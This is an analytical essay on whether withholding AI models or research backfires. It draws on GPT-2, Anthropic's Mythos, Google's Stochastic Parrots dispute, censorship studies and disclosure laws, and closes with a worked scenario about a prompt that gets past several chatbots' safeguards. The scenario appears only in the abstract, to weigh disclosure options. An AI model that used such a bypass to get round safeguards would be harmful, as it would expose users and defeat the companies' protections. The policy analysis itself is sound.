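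Judging by the Chrome result, an open model came close to Mythos after about four months. That is at the fast end of the normal range, so it is little evidence that Anthropic's warning sped anyone up. However, one test is weak evidence that the two models are equal. We also can't rule out a small effect, because the baseline is too uncertain for us to detect a speedup of a few weeks.

Open copies overtook GPT-2 in four to seven months, by Shevlane's estimate, which is similar to the lag in 2026. This doesn't show that the refusal to release GPT-2 had no effect, because the normal lag in 2019 may have been different. The lag has varied since then. Open models took more than two years to match GPT-3, and it was more than a year before Meta published one similar in ability to GPT-4. The lag depends a good deal on whether a company rich enough to train such a model is willing to give it away.

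### Did GPT-2 create its own successors' copyists?

These intervals could miss a slower effect. OpenAI's refusal prompted Leahy to copy GPT-2. His copy stayed private, but making it taught him how to train such a model, and a year later he helped found EleutherAI, which published the best-known open imitations of GPT-3. Part of EleutherAI's work might therefore be a delayed result of the warning about GPT-2.

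We can roughly estimate the size of that effect from other groups' releases. Meta published a 30-billion-parameter model for researchers in May 2022. EleutherAI had released a 20-billion-parameter model three months earlier and a 6-billion-parameter one about eleven months earlier. If Leahy's experience in 2019 was essential to EleutherAI, the refusal may have brought open models of these sizes forward by between three months and a year. But the group had other founders, and GPT-3 gave them a reason to start regardless of what had happened to GPT-2. The comparison is also imperfect because Meta trained its models partly on text that EleutherAI had collected.

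The GPT-2 episode also discouraged the release of later models. Cameron told Shevlane that OpenAI had made "a loud enough noise" about misuse to change other companies' incentives, and that Microsoft had withheld Turing-NLG's weights because of worries about machine-written text. Turing-NLG was nearly as large as the model EleutherAI released two years later. If OpenAI's warning kept Turing-NLG private, the resulting delay was longer than any that Leahy's group could have removed.

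### Usefulness, cost or the warning?

Usefulness seems to be the best guide to whether people will try to copy a model. Scientists needed AlphaFold 3 for their work, and companies could sell something like GPT-3 or o1. Few outsiders needed Turing-NLG once GPT-3 existed. OpenMythos got 10,000 stars without any trained weights, which suggests that interest alone is a poor guide.

Cost is a better guide to how long copying will take, if we compare it with the funds of those willing to publish. BLOOM and the model underlying R1 each cost several million dollars to train, by their makers' figures. BLOOM came two years after GPT-3, the model it was meant to match, while R1 came only four months after o1. DeepSeek had its own uses for the underlying model, which it released in December 2024, so matching o1 added only the last and cheapest step. Volunteers who depend on borrowed computers must cover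 the whole cost, which is why they could copy GPT-2 but not GPT-3.

A public warning is the weakest predictor of whether others will copy a withheld model. People copied AlphaFold 3 and o1 within four to six months, although neither developer had said it was withholding anything because of danger. Nobody has published a system equal to Pluribus, despite headlines that it could wreck an industry. But a warning might still influence someone like Leahy, who has the skill to copy a model and no other reason to choose one over another.

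These eight cases can't settle whether others would have copied the models without a public warning. Google also gave safety as a reason for holding back Meena, but only GPT-2's developer prominently warned the public, so any estimate of such a warning's effect rests on one model. The cases also come from different years, when computing prices differed and different companies were giving models away. People remember the models that were copied, which makes copying look more common than it is. In all eight cases the developer announced the model, so they don't show how often others would have built it without hearing about it.

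## How often does suppressing information backfire?

Governments, courts, companies and school boards suppress information every day, far more often than AI developers publicly withhold models, and researchers have measured some of the results. Most of these cases differ from a developer keeping its own model, but they are the best available guide to how often trying to hide something brings it a larger audience.

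### The cases nobody hears about

Bradshaw noticed that articles on the Streisand effect recycle the same ten or so examples. Suppression usually makes the news only when it backfires. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 attempts to suppress information backfire and all 100 are reported, while only 20 of the other 9,900 ever become known. Someone who collected every known case would find that 100 out of 120, or 83 per cent, had backfired, although the true rate was 1 per cent.

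Jansen and Martin also object that the literature, including their own examples, has no control group. They think the powerful usually get their way, and note that schools and employers routinely ban things without any backlash. One of their cases shows how successful suppression goes unnoticed. An American hospital settled with Phillip Bonaffini, whose wife had died after catching an infection there, on condition that he not discuss the case. In 2002 a newspaper quoted him and the hospital sued, then dropped the suit when reporters took his side. We know about this agreement because it broke down, but many others presumably hold and can't be counted.

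A secret can also leak for years without becoming widely known. Jansen and Martin compare such cases to an onion, in which a few people at the centre know nearly everything and each layer further out knows less. Investigators in Britain found signs of Echelon, an electronic spying system run by the United States and four allies, in the 1970s and 1980s. Nicky Hager's book about it, published in New Zealand in 1996, reached only a small audience. Most people had never heard of such a programme until Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013.

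Jansen and Martin list five tactics that suppressors use to limit outrage. They hide the suppression, belittle the target, describe events in their own favour, send complaints through official channels, and threaten or reward the people involved. Streisand could do little of this once reporters had found her lawsuit, and her demand for $50 million made people angrier. The list explains how a suppressor might avoid a backlash but not how many do, because Jansen and Martin chose their cases to illustrate the tactics.

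Europe's "right to be forgotten" comes closer to supplying the missing total. Since 2014 Europeans have been able to ask Google to stop showing particular links in searches for their name. *Five years of the right to be forgotten*, a study by Google staff, covers requests to remove 3.2 million links. *The Right to be Forgotten in the Media* (Xue, Magno and colleagues, 2016) puts the total at about 1.5 million by May 2016, of which Google had removed some 43 per cent, or roughly 650,000. By then four British news organisations had responded by publishing lists of their own articles affected by removals, 283 links in all. These newsrooms therefore publicly resisted about one removal in every 2,000, which did not necessarily bring the articles more readers.

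### What researchers counted

Several studies have measured what happens after suppression, but only some of them measured demand for the thing suppressed.

| What somebody suppressed or took away | What the researchers counted | Did the thing itself attract more interest? |
|---|---|---|
| News articles in Google searches for a person's name | Searches and tweets about the person | For fewer than half of the people |
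| Instagram in China, 2014 | Instagram users, and use of other blocked sites | No, it lost almost half its users, while other blocked sites gained |
| YouTube and leaked recordings in Pakistan and Turkey, 2008 to 2014 | Website rankings, searches and views of one video | Searches rose, but YouTube's rank in Pakistan fell |
| Critics of the Saudi government, 2010 to 2017 | Tweets by the critics and their followers, and searches | Searches for the critics rose |
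| Books banned in the United States | Library loans | Yes, by about 12 per cent |
| One of four records offered as a gift, 1966 | How much people liked each record | Yes, among people promised a choice |

Xue and colleagues identified the 80 people who had asked Google to remove 103 of the 283 articles. They compared searches and tweets about each person in the two months before a news organisation republished the link and the two months after. Google had enough search data for only 22 of the 80. Searches rose for 10 and fell for 12. Of the 44 people mentioned on Twitter, 20 were mentioned more after republication and 24 less. We would expect about half to rise if republishing had made no difference.

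Where tweets increased, they increased ninefold on average, while the falls averaged a little over twofold. Most of the people with increases had hardly any tweets to begin with, so a handful of new ones would produce a large ratio. A few may have suffered badly, but Xue and colleagues accept that chance could explain the peaks. They also suspect that the effect would have been stronger if the news organisations had printed the names beside the links. Even so, these people's attempts at suppression had already become public, which is when a Streisand effect should be most likely.

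### Blocked websites and jailed critics

China blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, three days after protests began in Hong Kong. In an interview with Stanford CIS, an internet research centre, the political scientist Margaret Roberts described the paper she and Will Hobbs wrote about the block. In their sample, the number of users whose posts carried a location in mainland China fell from about 6,400 a day to about 3,400, and the block brought no surge in new users.

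To reach Instagram, the remaining users needed a virtual private network (VPN), which connects through a computer abroad. One VPN app rose in a day from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in China. A VPN also opens other blocked sites, including Twitter, and on the day of the block new Twitter accounts in the sample jumped by more than 600 per cent. Many of the new users followed entertainers, but some began reading about politics within days. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. They distinguish it from the Streisand effect because people were trying to keep a habit and had no special interest in what the government was hiding.

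Hobbs and Roberts expect a gateway effect when a block is sudden, there is no good substitute for what was blocked, and people are unlikely to be punished for getting around it. Ordinary censorship seems to work much better. They roughly estimate that before China blocked Instagram in 2014, Hong Kong had 65 times as many Twitter users per internet user as the mainland, where people needed a VPN to reach Twitter. Roberts told Stanford CIS that most internet users are impatient, so making something slightly harder to reach can change what they read.

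Nobody has formed habits around a model that its developer has never released, so the gateway effect could matter more when a developer takes a model away, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Some customers may have learned to run an open model while those models were unavailable and kept using it afterwards, but they had had access to Fable for less than two weeks, and nobody has measured how many switched.

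Nabi, in *R̶e̶s̶i̶s̶t̶a̶n̶c̶e̶ censorship is futile*, drew a much more sweeping conclusion from Pakistan and Turkey. He argued that blocking YouTube had not affected its popularity, because it stayed among the 11 most visited sites in Pakistan during a ban that began in September 2012. But YouTube had ranked fourth there in 2011, and it ranked between ninth and eleventh in 2013 and 2014. These figures suggest that the ban deterred some people, though the true fall may have been smaller if the ranking service counted some VPN users as foreigners.

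Nabi's evidence on searches is better. Pakistanis searched much more for the film *Fitna* after their government blocked YouTube over it in February 2008. In Turkey, searches for the account that was leaking recordings of the prime minister peaked in January 2014, when the government blocked SoundCloud, although the leaks had begun earlier. But governments tend to block things just as they become popular, so a growing scandal could cause both the block and the searches. For two other Pakistani bans, Nabi admits he could not tell whether the upload or the block drove the interest, because they happened so close together.

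Only one of Nabi's measurements recorded people reaching suppressed material, and it covered a single video, the only one for which he could obtain figures. The video, a recording that allegedly showed Turkey's prime minister discussing building permits, went onto YouTube in February 2014, and its daily views rose sharply after the block in March. Turkey also held local elections at the end of that month, which would have interested people in the recording anyway.

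*How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent* (Pan and Siegel, 2020) examines a harsher kind of suppression. It covers 36 well-known Saudis whom the government had imprisoned for what they wrote online and who still had active Twitter accounts, and draws on more than 300 million tweets. After their release, the critics posted less and stopped calling for reform. Their followers criticised the monarchy more, while prominent dissenters who had not been arrested carried on as before. Bradshaw describes the followers' increase as not statistically significant, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that the prisoners changed.

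Searches for the imprisoned critics also rose, so the arrests attracted attention. But Pan and Siegel wanted to know how the public reacted, so they chose people whose arrests the press had reported widely. Their results can't show what happens when a government arrests somebody obscure. They also measured criticism of the government in general, and a follower could be angry at the government without having read anything the prisoner wrote.

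### Books and records people were told they couldn't have

Library loans are a more direct measure of demand. Uttara Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compared loans of books banned in the United States with loans of similar books that had not been banned. Bans increased loans of the banned books by about 12 per cent on average, including in states that had not banned them. This is the clearest Streisand effect among these studies, though it is far smaller than the one Streisand experienced. The increase also depended on readers being able to find the books elsewhere. Readers cannot do that with an AI result if the only copy is on the developer's computers.

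Psychologists have tested the motive more directly. In his 1966 theory of reactance, Jack Brehm argued that people who lose a freedom they thought they had will want the lost option more. He and his colleagues asked students to rate four records and promised some of them that they could choose one to keep. The others expected the experimenters to choose for them. When the students came back, the experimenters told some from each group that the record they had ranked third was unavailable. Of these students, those who had expected to choose now liked the record more, but the others did not. In 1973 Stephen Worchel and Susan Arnold found that students who heard that somebody had censored a speech wanted to hear it more.

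Like the experiments on secret documents, both studies measured people's opinions, not how much effort or money they would spend. The condition in Brehm's experiment is more useful because it suggests that a refusal annoys people mainly when they had expected to get what was refused. That fits the anger of AI researchers over GPT-2. Few of them could have expected Anthropic to give away Mythos, since the company had always sold access to its models and kept the weights private.

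### Google and the "stochastic parrots"

The best-known attempt by an AI company to suppress a paper was Google's, in late 2020. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's AI ethics team, had written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with several colleagues, the University of Washington linguist Emily Bender, and Bender's student Angelina McMillan-Major. The paper warned that very large language models use a lot of energy and absorb prejudice from their training text. It also compared the models to parrots, because they put words together by probability without knowing what the words mean.

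Gebru said Google's internal reviewers had approved the paper before she and her co-authors submitted it to a conference in October. In November a vice-president told her to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. Gebru replied with conditions, including being told who had objected and why, and said she would agree on a date to leave if Google refused. She also wrote to an internal mailing list criticising how the company treated women and minorities. On 2 December Google told her it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

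Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, gave staff a different account. He wrote that the paper went to review only a day before its deadline, when Google required two weeks, and that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Some of Gebru's colleagues replied that Google often approved papers on shorter notice. The two sides still disagree about whether she resigned and whether the review was ordinary. Neither disputes that Google's managers objected to the paper. Whatever their reasons, trying to stop its authors from publishing it under Google's name was suppression.

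Two days after Gebru's departure, *MIT Technology Review* published a summary of the paper, using a copy Bender supplied. She asked the magazine not to print the full text because the authors did not want an early draft in circulation. About 2,700 Google employees and 4,300 other people signed a letter of protest. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised to staff that the affair had made some of them doubt their place at the company. In February 2021 Google fired Mitchell, saying she had broken its security rules by copying files out of the company. The paper appeared in March, with Mitchell listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

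Google's response resembled several of the tactics on Jansen and Martin's list. It relied on an official procedure, questioned the quality of the work and described Gebru's departure as her own decision. These tactics did not contain the outrage, because Gebru had a large following and could answer each point in public. Bender did not work for Google, so Google had no authority over her copy of the paper.

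By 2024, other researchers had cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" several thousand times, and the American Dialect Society had chosen "stochastic parrot" as its AI-related word of the year for 2023. Google's attempt to stop the paper doesn't explain all of this attention. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 started a worldwide argument about whether language models understand anything, and the paper had already supplied a memorable phrase for it. Gebru's 2018 paper with Joy Buolamwini, which showed that commercial face-analysis software made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women, also collected thousands of citations, though no employer had tried to stop it. Later search figures would reflect the same mix of causes.

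The attention in December 2020 is much easier to explain. Nearly all the coverage was about how Google had treated Gebru, and newspapers seldom cover a paper that a conference has not yet accepted. This was a Streisand effect in the strict sense, because people who knew nothing about language models heard of the paper only after Google tried to stop it. They could read it for free when it appeared a few months later.

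A developer that withholds its own model is in a different position from Google, which interfered with a paper whose authors wanted to publish it. One of them worked elsewhere and already had the text. Many protesters cared more about a prominent Black researcher losing her job than about how much energy computers use. When Anthropic withheld Mythos, nobody had lost a job and no outside author had a copy to send to reporters.

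The distinction might not hold if a developer's own staff disagreed with its decision. Craig Gidney, for example, had wanted to publish Google's quantum circuits. If Google had forbidden him to mention them and he had resigned in protest, the story would have involved a victim as well as withheld information. He could also have described much of the method from memory, whereas unhappy employees who leave an AI company do not normally take the model weights with them.

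### What this suggests about AI

Given these studies, suppression probably does not usually backfire. Instagram lost users, YouTube probably did too, and most people who asked Google to remove a link did not become better known, even when a newspaper drew attention to it. Banned books gained readers, but only modestly. If refusing to release a model increased attempts to copy it by the same 12 per cent, 25 attempts would become 28. This is only an illustration, because replicating a model is much harder than borrowing a book.

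None of the studies looked at a developer withholding its own work, and nearly all of them measured large populations. Guo warns that the usual signs of censorship backfire, such as people trusting the media less, capture only one of several kinds. Bradshaw thinks that backfires large enough for the national news are rare, and that smaller ones within particular communities are easier to set off and more common. He has no count to support this, but it is plausible because specialists will notice disputes in their own field that no newspaper would cover.

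As with the scuba company, a small backfire can do harm if it reaches the right people, who for a withheld AI model may be a few dozen engineers. Suppose 40 teams are able to copy a model, and a refusal to release it raises the number trying from two to six. Four more teams searching the internet would make no visible difference to Google's figures, which could not register searches for 58 of the 80 people Xue and colleagues identified. Flat search interest would therefore not show that the refusal had been harmless.

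The quantum circuits that Google withheld are a better guide to this kind of audience. At least 100 people joined the contest to design such circuits, which is negligible by Twitter's standards but large for that field, though we can't tell how many joined because of the secrecy. To find out, somebody would have to ask competent teams what they were working on before a developer refused to publish, then ask them again some months later. Shevlane's interviews about GPT-2 come closest, but he talked to people after the event and had little reason to interview those who had never thought of copying the model.

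## How can a developer hold a result back and draw less attention to it?

A developer can partly control how many people notice that it is withholding something. OpenAI could have published the smallest GPT-2 in 2019 without mentioning the larger ones, and Anthropic could have kept selling its older models while it tested Mythos. But most ways of attracting less attention also keep information from people who could use it to protect themselves.

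| Option | Who learns what, and when | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | Only staff know, until somebody leaks the result or finds it independently | Defenders get no warning, and nobody outside can check the result |
| Delay publication | Everyone learns everything, some months late | Defenders wait as long as attackers, and a rival may publish first |
| Release a smaller version without drama | The public gets the weaker version at once, and experts may guess that a stronger one exists | The small version helps others build the large one |
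| Restrict access as a routine matter | Customers learn at launch that some functions need approval | Someone must vet the applicants, and any approved user may leak |
| Give the details only to vetted parties | Chosen defenders learn them now, and the public learns later or never | Defenders who are not on the list stay exposed |
| Announce loudly | Everyone learns at once that the result exists, and usually why it matters | Replicators and attackers learn it too |

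A developer can combine these approaches or switch between them, but not in every order. When it is unsure, it has a reason to start quietly, because it can announce the result later but can't withdraw an announcement.

### The case for being loud

A public announcement is the only way to warn some defenders. Anthropic chose about fifty organisations to receive Mythos, mostly large suppliers of widely used software. An essay by Bruce Schneier and David Lie on Schneier on Security points out that this left out the makers of medical devices, industrial control systems and regional banking software. The announcement was the only warning these companies got. Mythos on its own was probably worst at finding flaws in such unusual code, but an attacker who knew the field could make up for that.

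A developer that publicizes what it is withholding also invites outsiders to check its claim, but they need information to do so. Schneier and Lie's essay called for independent audits, compulsory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for academics and specialists in neglected fields. One reader replied that the essay ignored the risk of abuse, which would grow once professors shared the model with their graduate students. Publishing performance figures would avoid this problem, because Anthropic could report how often Mythos raised false alarms without giving anyone access to the model.

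An announcement may also change what other developers do, as OpenAI hoped with GPT-2. Some evidence comes from Elastic's *Why we release our security research*, a post that researchers at the security company Endgame wrote a week after OpenAI's announcement, before Endgame joined Elastic. Some of them had helped OpenAI's staff write the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI. The researchers noticed that people in some security circles were already discussing the refusal to release GPT-2 more than they had discussed the report. Discussion doesn't necessarily change behaviour, but the row apparently made NVIDIA and Microsoft more cautious.

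Developers who publicize what they withhold also make predictions that defenders may rely on. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*, Anthropic estimated in April that other companies would need six to eighteen months to release a model as good at hacking as Mythos. Within about a month, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company in two of ten attempts. Mythos had completed it in three, a difference that could easily be luck. Epoch AI later found that the gap was larger than this test suggested, but a bank that had counted on eighteen months to make repairs would still have planned badly.

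The White House cited national security in urging Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Axios. Meanwhile, OpenAI was signing up federal agencies, state governments and American allies for its own restricted models. Anthropic had made Mythos famous for being dangerous, which may have made it harder to give more defenders access.

### The case for being quiet

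A developer that says nothing doesn't show other teams that the result is possible, and nobody can accuse it of boasting. If a few dozen teams could replicate the result but most doubt it can be done, staying quiet may be worth more than any safeguard the developer could add later.

Staying silent about a result draws attention, however, when people expect to hear about it. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in 2025 without a model card. On 2 April a Google spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the model had been tested before release and that the card was "forthcoming". A week later Google still hadn't published it, and *Fortune* ran a story about its absence. The card might have interested a few hundred specialists, but its absence gave reporters a story about a company neglecting its safety promises.

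A developer might draw less attention to a withheld result by making secrecy routine. Bradshaw notes that routine secrecy makes any one secret harder to single out and makes less interesting news. Suppose a laboratory produces 100 results a year, five of which would be valuable to an attacker. If it withholds only those five, anyone who hears that a result is secret knows it is worth stealing. If it withholds all 100, any one secret has a 5 per cent chance of being worth stealing. Bradshaw suggests that an organisation might accept a few embarrassing backfires while it builds a reputation for secrecy, to protect more important secrets later.

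He is wary of the idea himself, because general secretiveness can also attract people, and some may investigate out of spite. He thinks the strategy suits large organisations such as Apple or the National Security Agency better than individuals, and only if their computer security is very good.

The security matters because the 5 per cent applies to someone who goes after one secret at a time. A thief who copies the whole archive gets the five valuable results along with the 95 dull ones, and can sort them afterwards. People found Anthropic's leaked draft about Mythos among thousands of other files.

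### DeepMind's six-month rule

Google DeepMind appears to have made secrecy routine. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the laboratory had tightened its rules on publishing research. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), which summarises the report, says some papers had to wait six months and researchers needed several people's approval before publishing. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* says the delay applied to work the company considered strategic. It quotes a current researcher who could not imagine Google now publishing its paper on the Transformer, the design behind OpenAI's GPT models.

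The *Financial Times* cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). All of these accounts rest on that one article, so they don't confirm one another.

A rule that covers a whole class of papers doesn't single out any of them. The coverage was about the rule, so an outsider who read it would not have learned which results Google was holding back. DeepMind therefore got the benefit Bradshaw describes, though it drew some criticism.

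But routine delay can hide embarrassing results as easily as dangerous ones. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports researchers' claims that the company held back work in which Google's own models did worse, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. If another company adopted the same rule for safety reasons, outsiders couldn't tell that its reasons were different. A six-month delay also wouldn't protect much when open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, because a rival might well publish something similar before it ended.

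### Did restriction become boring in 2026?

If Bradshaw is right, restricted models should have drawn less news coverage as companies got used to restricting them. Nobody seems to have published a count of the articles, so the best evidence is how writers treated each release.

Later restrictions seem to have drawn less attention than Mythos, which brought bankers to Washington in April. When OpenAI restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber soon afterwards, Schneier and Lie mentioned the decision in a single bracketed sentence in their essay about Mythos. OpenAI then sold GPT-5.5 with strict safeguards and gave vetted defenders a less restricted version through its Trusted Access programme. The Axios article about GPT-5.5 led with how close it came to Mythos and mentioned the restrictions on both models further down. By November, Help Net Security's headline about Mythos 5.2 was on the model's better bug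 hunting, as it might be for any other product, although only approved organisations could use it.

Declining interest in restriction could explain this, but so could differences between the two releases. Mythos came first, was a bigger advance than GPT-5.5, and would have made news at launch without any restriction. Most people also had much less reason to feel shut out of GPT-5.5, because the public could use it in some form, whereas in April the public could not use Mythos at all.

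In September OpenAI began selling its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, more widely but limited its most powerful hacking tools to a small group. Later that month Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. Customers could still buy Astra despite the restriction, but shelving GPT-6.1 left them with nothing new and was international news by itself. This fits Bradshaw's argument, since companies often restrict functions but seldom cancel a finished model. Another, simpler explanation is that a model that fails its maker's safety tests is a more alarming story than one that is too good at finding bugs.

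Attention to restricted access probably fell during 2026, but we can't say how much of the fall came from people getting used to it. Anthropic's releases would allow a better test, because the company restricted hacking abilities in April, June, September and November. Somebody could count how many articles in the week after each launch put the restriction in the headline. But from June onwards each restricted model had a public counterpart, so April would be hard to compare with the later launches.

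Whether reporters get used to restrictions also matters less than whether the people who might replicate the results do. An engineer at a rival company who sees every leading developer restrict its hacking tools learns little from the next restriction, but he can infer from all of them together that such tools work.

### What researchers advise one another

In 2021, the Partnership on AI, which Salesforce had consulted about its CTRL model, published recommendations on risky research. It advised research leaders to consider possible harms early in a project and to praise staff who point them out. It also advised conferences and journals to set up a separate review for papers that raise such concerns.

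Early review leaves open the option of saying nothing about a result, which was no longer possible when the US board took up the bird flu papers. Separate review could itself draw attention, because a list of the papers a conference had sent to it would show outsiders which findings experts consider dangerous. The organisers would need to keep that list confidential.

Researchers at Endgame published a program that altered malicious software until detectors missed it. They released the best known defence at the same time, and judged that attackers already had easier ways to avoid detection. They advised other researchers to have people with no stake in the publication debate it first, to warn those it affects and give them plenty of time, and to expect public criticism. They also asked critics to give researchers the benefit of the doubt, since a decision to release or withhold may rest on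 discussions that outsiders haven't heard.

They suggested an independent review for any model that its makers think too dangerous to release. If the reviewers agreed about the danger, someone would publish a report that included a way to reduce the harm. Replicators would still learn that the model existed, but the reviewers' confirmation would be harder to dismiss as advertising than OpenAI's warning was.

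### Where the law requires a notice

Developers of the largest models can no longer stay completely silent. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires any company that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to publish a report on each new model by the time it lets others use it. If the company's yearly revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risks, such as a model giving expert-level help with biological weapons.

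A company may redact these documents to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. In the published version, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". The law therefore makes companies announce redactions they could otherwise have made silently. The company must also keep the full text for five years.

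The company still has some choice about how interesting the notice sounds, because "trade secret" will attract fewer attackers than "public safety". But the law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith, so using that label to disguise a dangerous ability could be illegal. If every developer's reports soon contain dozens of such notices, readers may start to ignore them, and the law will have made secrecy routine in the way Bradshaw describes.

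The duty covers only the documents that the law requires. A company can leave a dangerous step out of a scientific paper without explaining the gap. It can also keep a finished model in the laboratory, or let outsiders use it mainly for evaluation, without publishing a report. Giving companies access to a model to repair their own software looks more like ordinary use, so a programme on the scale of Anthropic's Project Glasswing would probably require a report even if the developer ran it discreetly.

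A developer that withholds a result from the public may still have to report it to the state. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. The office keeps these summaries confidential. Developers also can't legally stop employees responsible for addressing such risks from reporting a serious danger to the authorities.

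New York has copied much of this. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the same duty to explain redactions and the same quarterly reports, enforced from January 2027. New York's penalties for breaking the publication rules go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's limit is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's yearly revenue.

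The European Union asks for less public disclosure. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for general-purpose AI, applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Those that sign agree to publish summaries of their safety reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, "with removals" to protect their safeguards and commercial secrets. The code does not ask them to mark the removals, so readers may not know that anything is missing. A company that publishes one version worldwide would presumably follow California's rule.

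The code is stricter about theft. A company that signs it must tell regulators within five days of learning that someone has stolen a model's weights. California's duty to report incidents covers stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. A developer could therefore have to report the theft of a withheld model to the EU but not to California, and neither rule would require it to tell the public.

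### One finding, six choices

Suppose a developer discovers a prompt that gets past the safeguards of its own chatbot and those of five other companies. Each company would need two months to fix the weakness once it knew the details. Twenty outside teams look for such prompts, and each has a 1 per cent chance per month of finding this one. These numbers are invented.

If the developer says nothing, it can repair its own chatbot. The chance that at least one outside team finds the trick is about 33 per cent within two months and 91 per cent within a year. The other five companies will be unprepared when that happens.

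If the developer waits six months before publishing, there is about a 70 per cent chance that somebody else finds the trick first. The wait helps the other companies only if the developer uses it to warn them.

The equivalent of a smaller release would be a short paper showing a weak form of the trick that works only on one old model. The paper would get little news coverage, but the twenty teams would read it. If it raised each team's chance of discovering the full trick to 5 per cent a month, the chance that at least one team would discover it within two months would be about 87 per cent.

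The developer could instead add the trick to the hundreds of safety tests it already runs for other companies, and tell them only whether their chatbots passed. Nobody would see anything unusual, but a company told only that its chatbot failed would have to work out why. If repairs then took four months, there would be about a 55 per cent chance that an outsider found the trick first.

Telling all five companies everything in confidence works better. Perhaps ten people at each would need to know, and if each of the 50 had a one in a thousand chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak would be 5 per cent. Combined with the 33 per cent, this makes the chance that an outsider has the trick before the repairs are finished about 36 per cent. The developer accepts three percentage points of extra risk, and in return all five companies are ready after two months. It can then publish the full method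 in an ordinary paper so that others can check it.

A widely publicized announcement on the first day might triple the number of teams looking and double each team's monthly chance of finding the result. The chance of discovery within two months would then be about 91 per cent. The five companies would start repairs no sooner than if the developer had phoned them.

The law could still force the developer to disclose that it is withholding something. If it put a new model on sale in California during the two months, and the trick had been part of its assessment of catastrophic risk, it might have to redact that passage and say why. An explanation such as "a weakness in safeguards that several companies are repairing" would reveal too much to the twenty teams, but the law lets the developer be vaguer when the detail itself would do harm.

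The best choice changes if the weakness is in an open model that 50,000 firms run on their own computers. The developer could not warn them all in confidence, because a leak would be almost certain with so many people informed. It would do better to prepare a fix quietly with the model's maker and publicize it widely on the day it was ready. As Kaminsky did with the DNS flaw, the developer would tell everyone to install the fix without saying how the attack worked. It should expect somebody to work that out within weeks.
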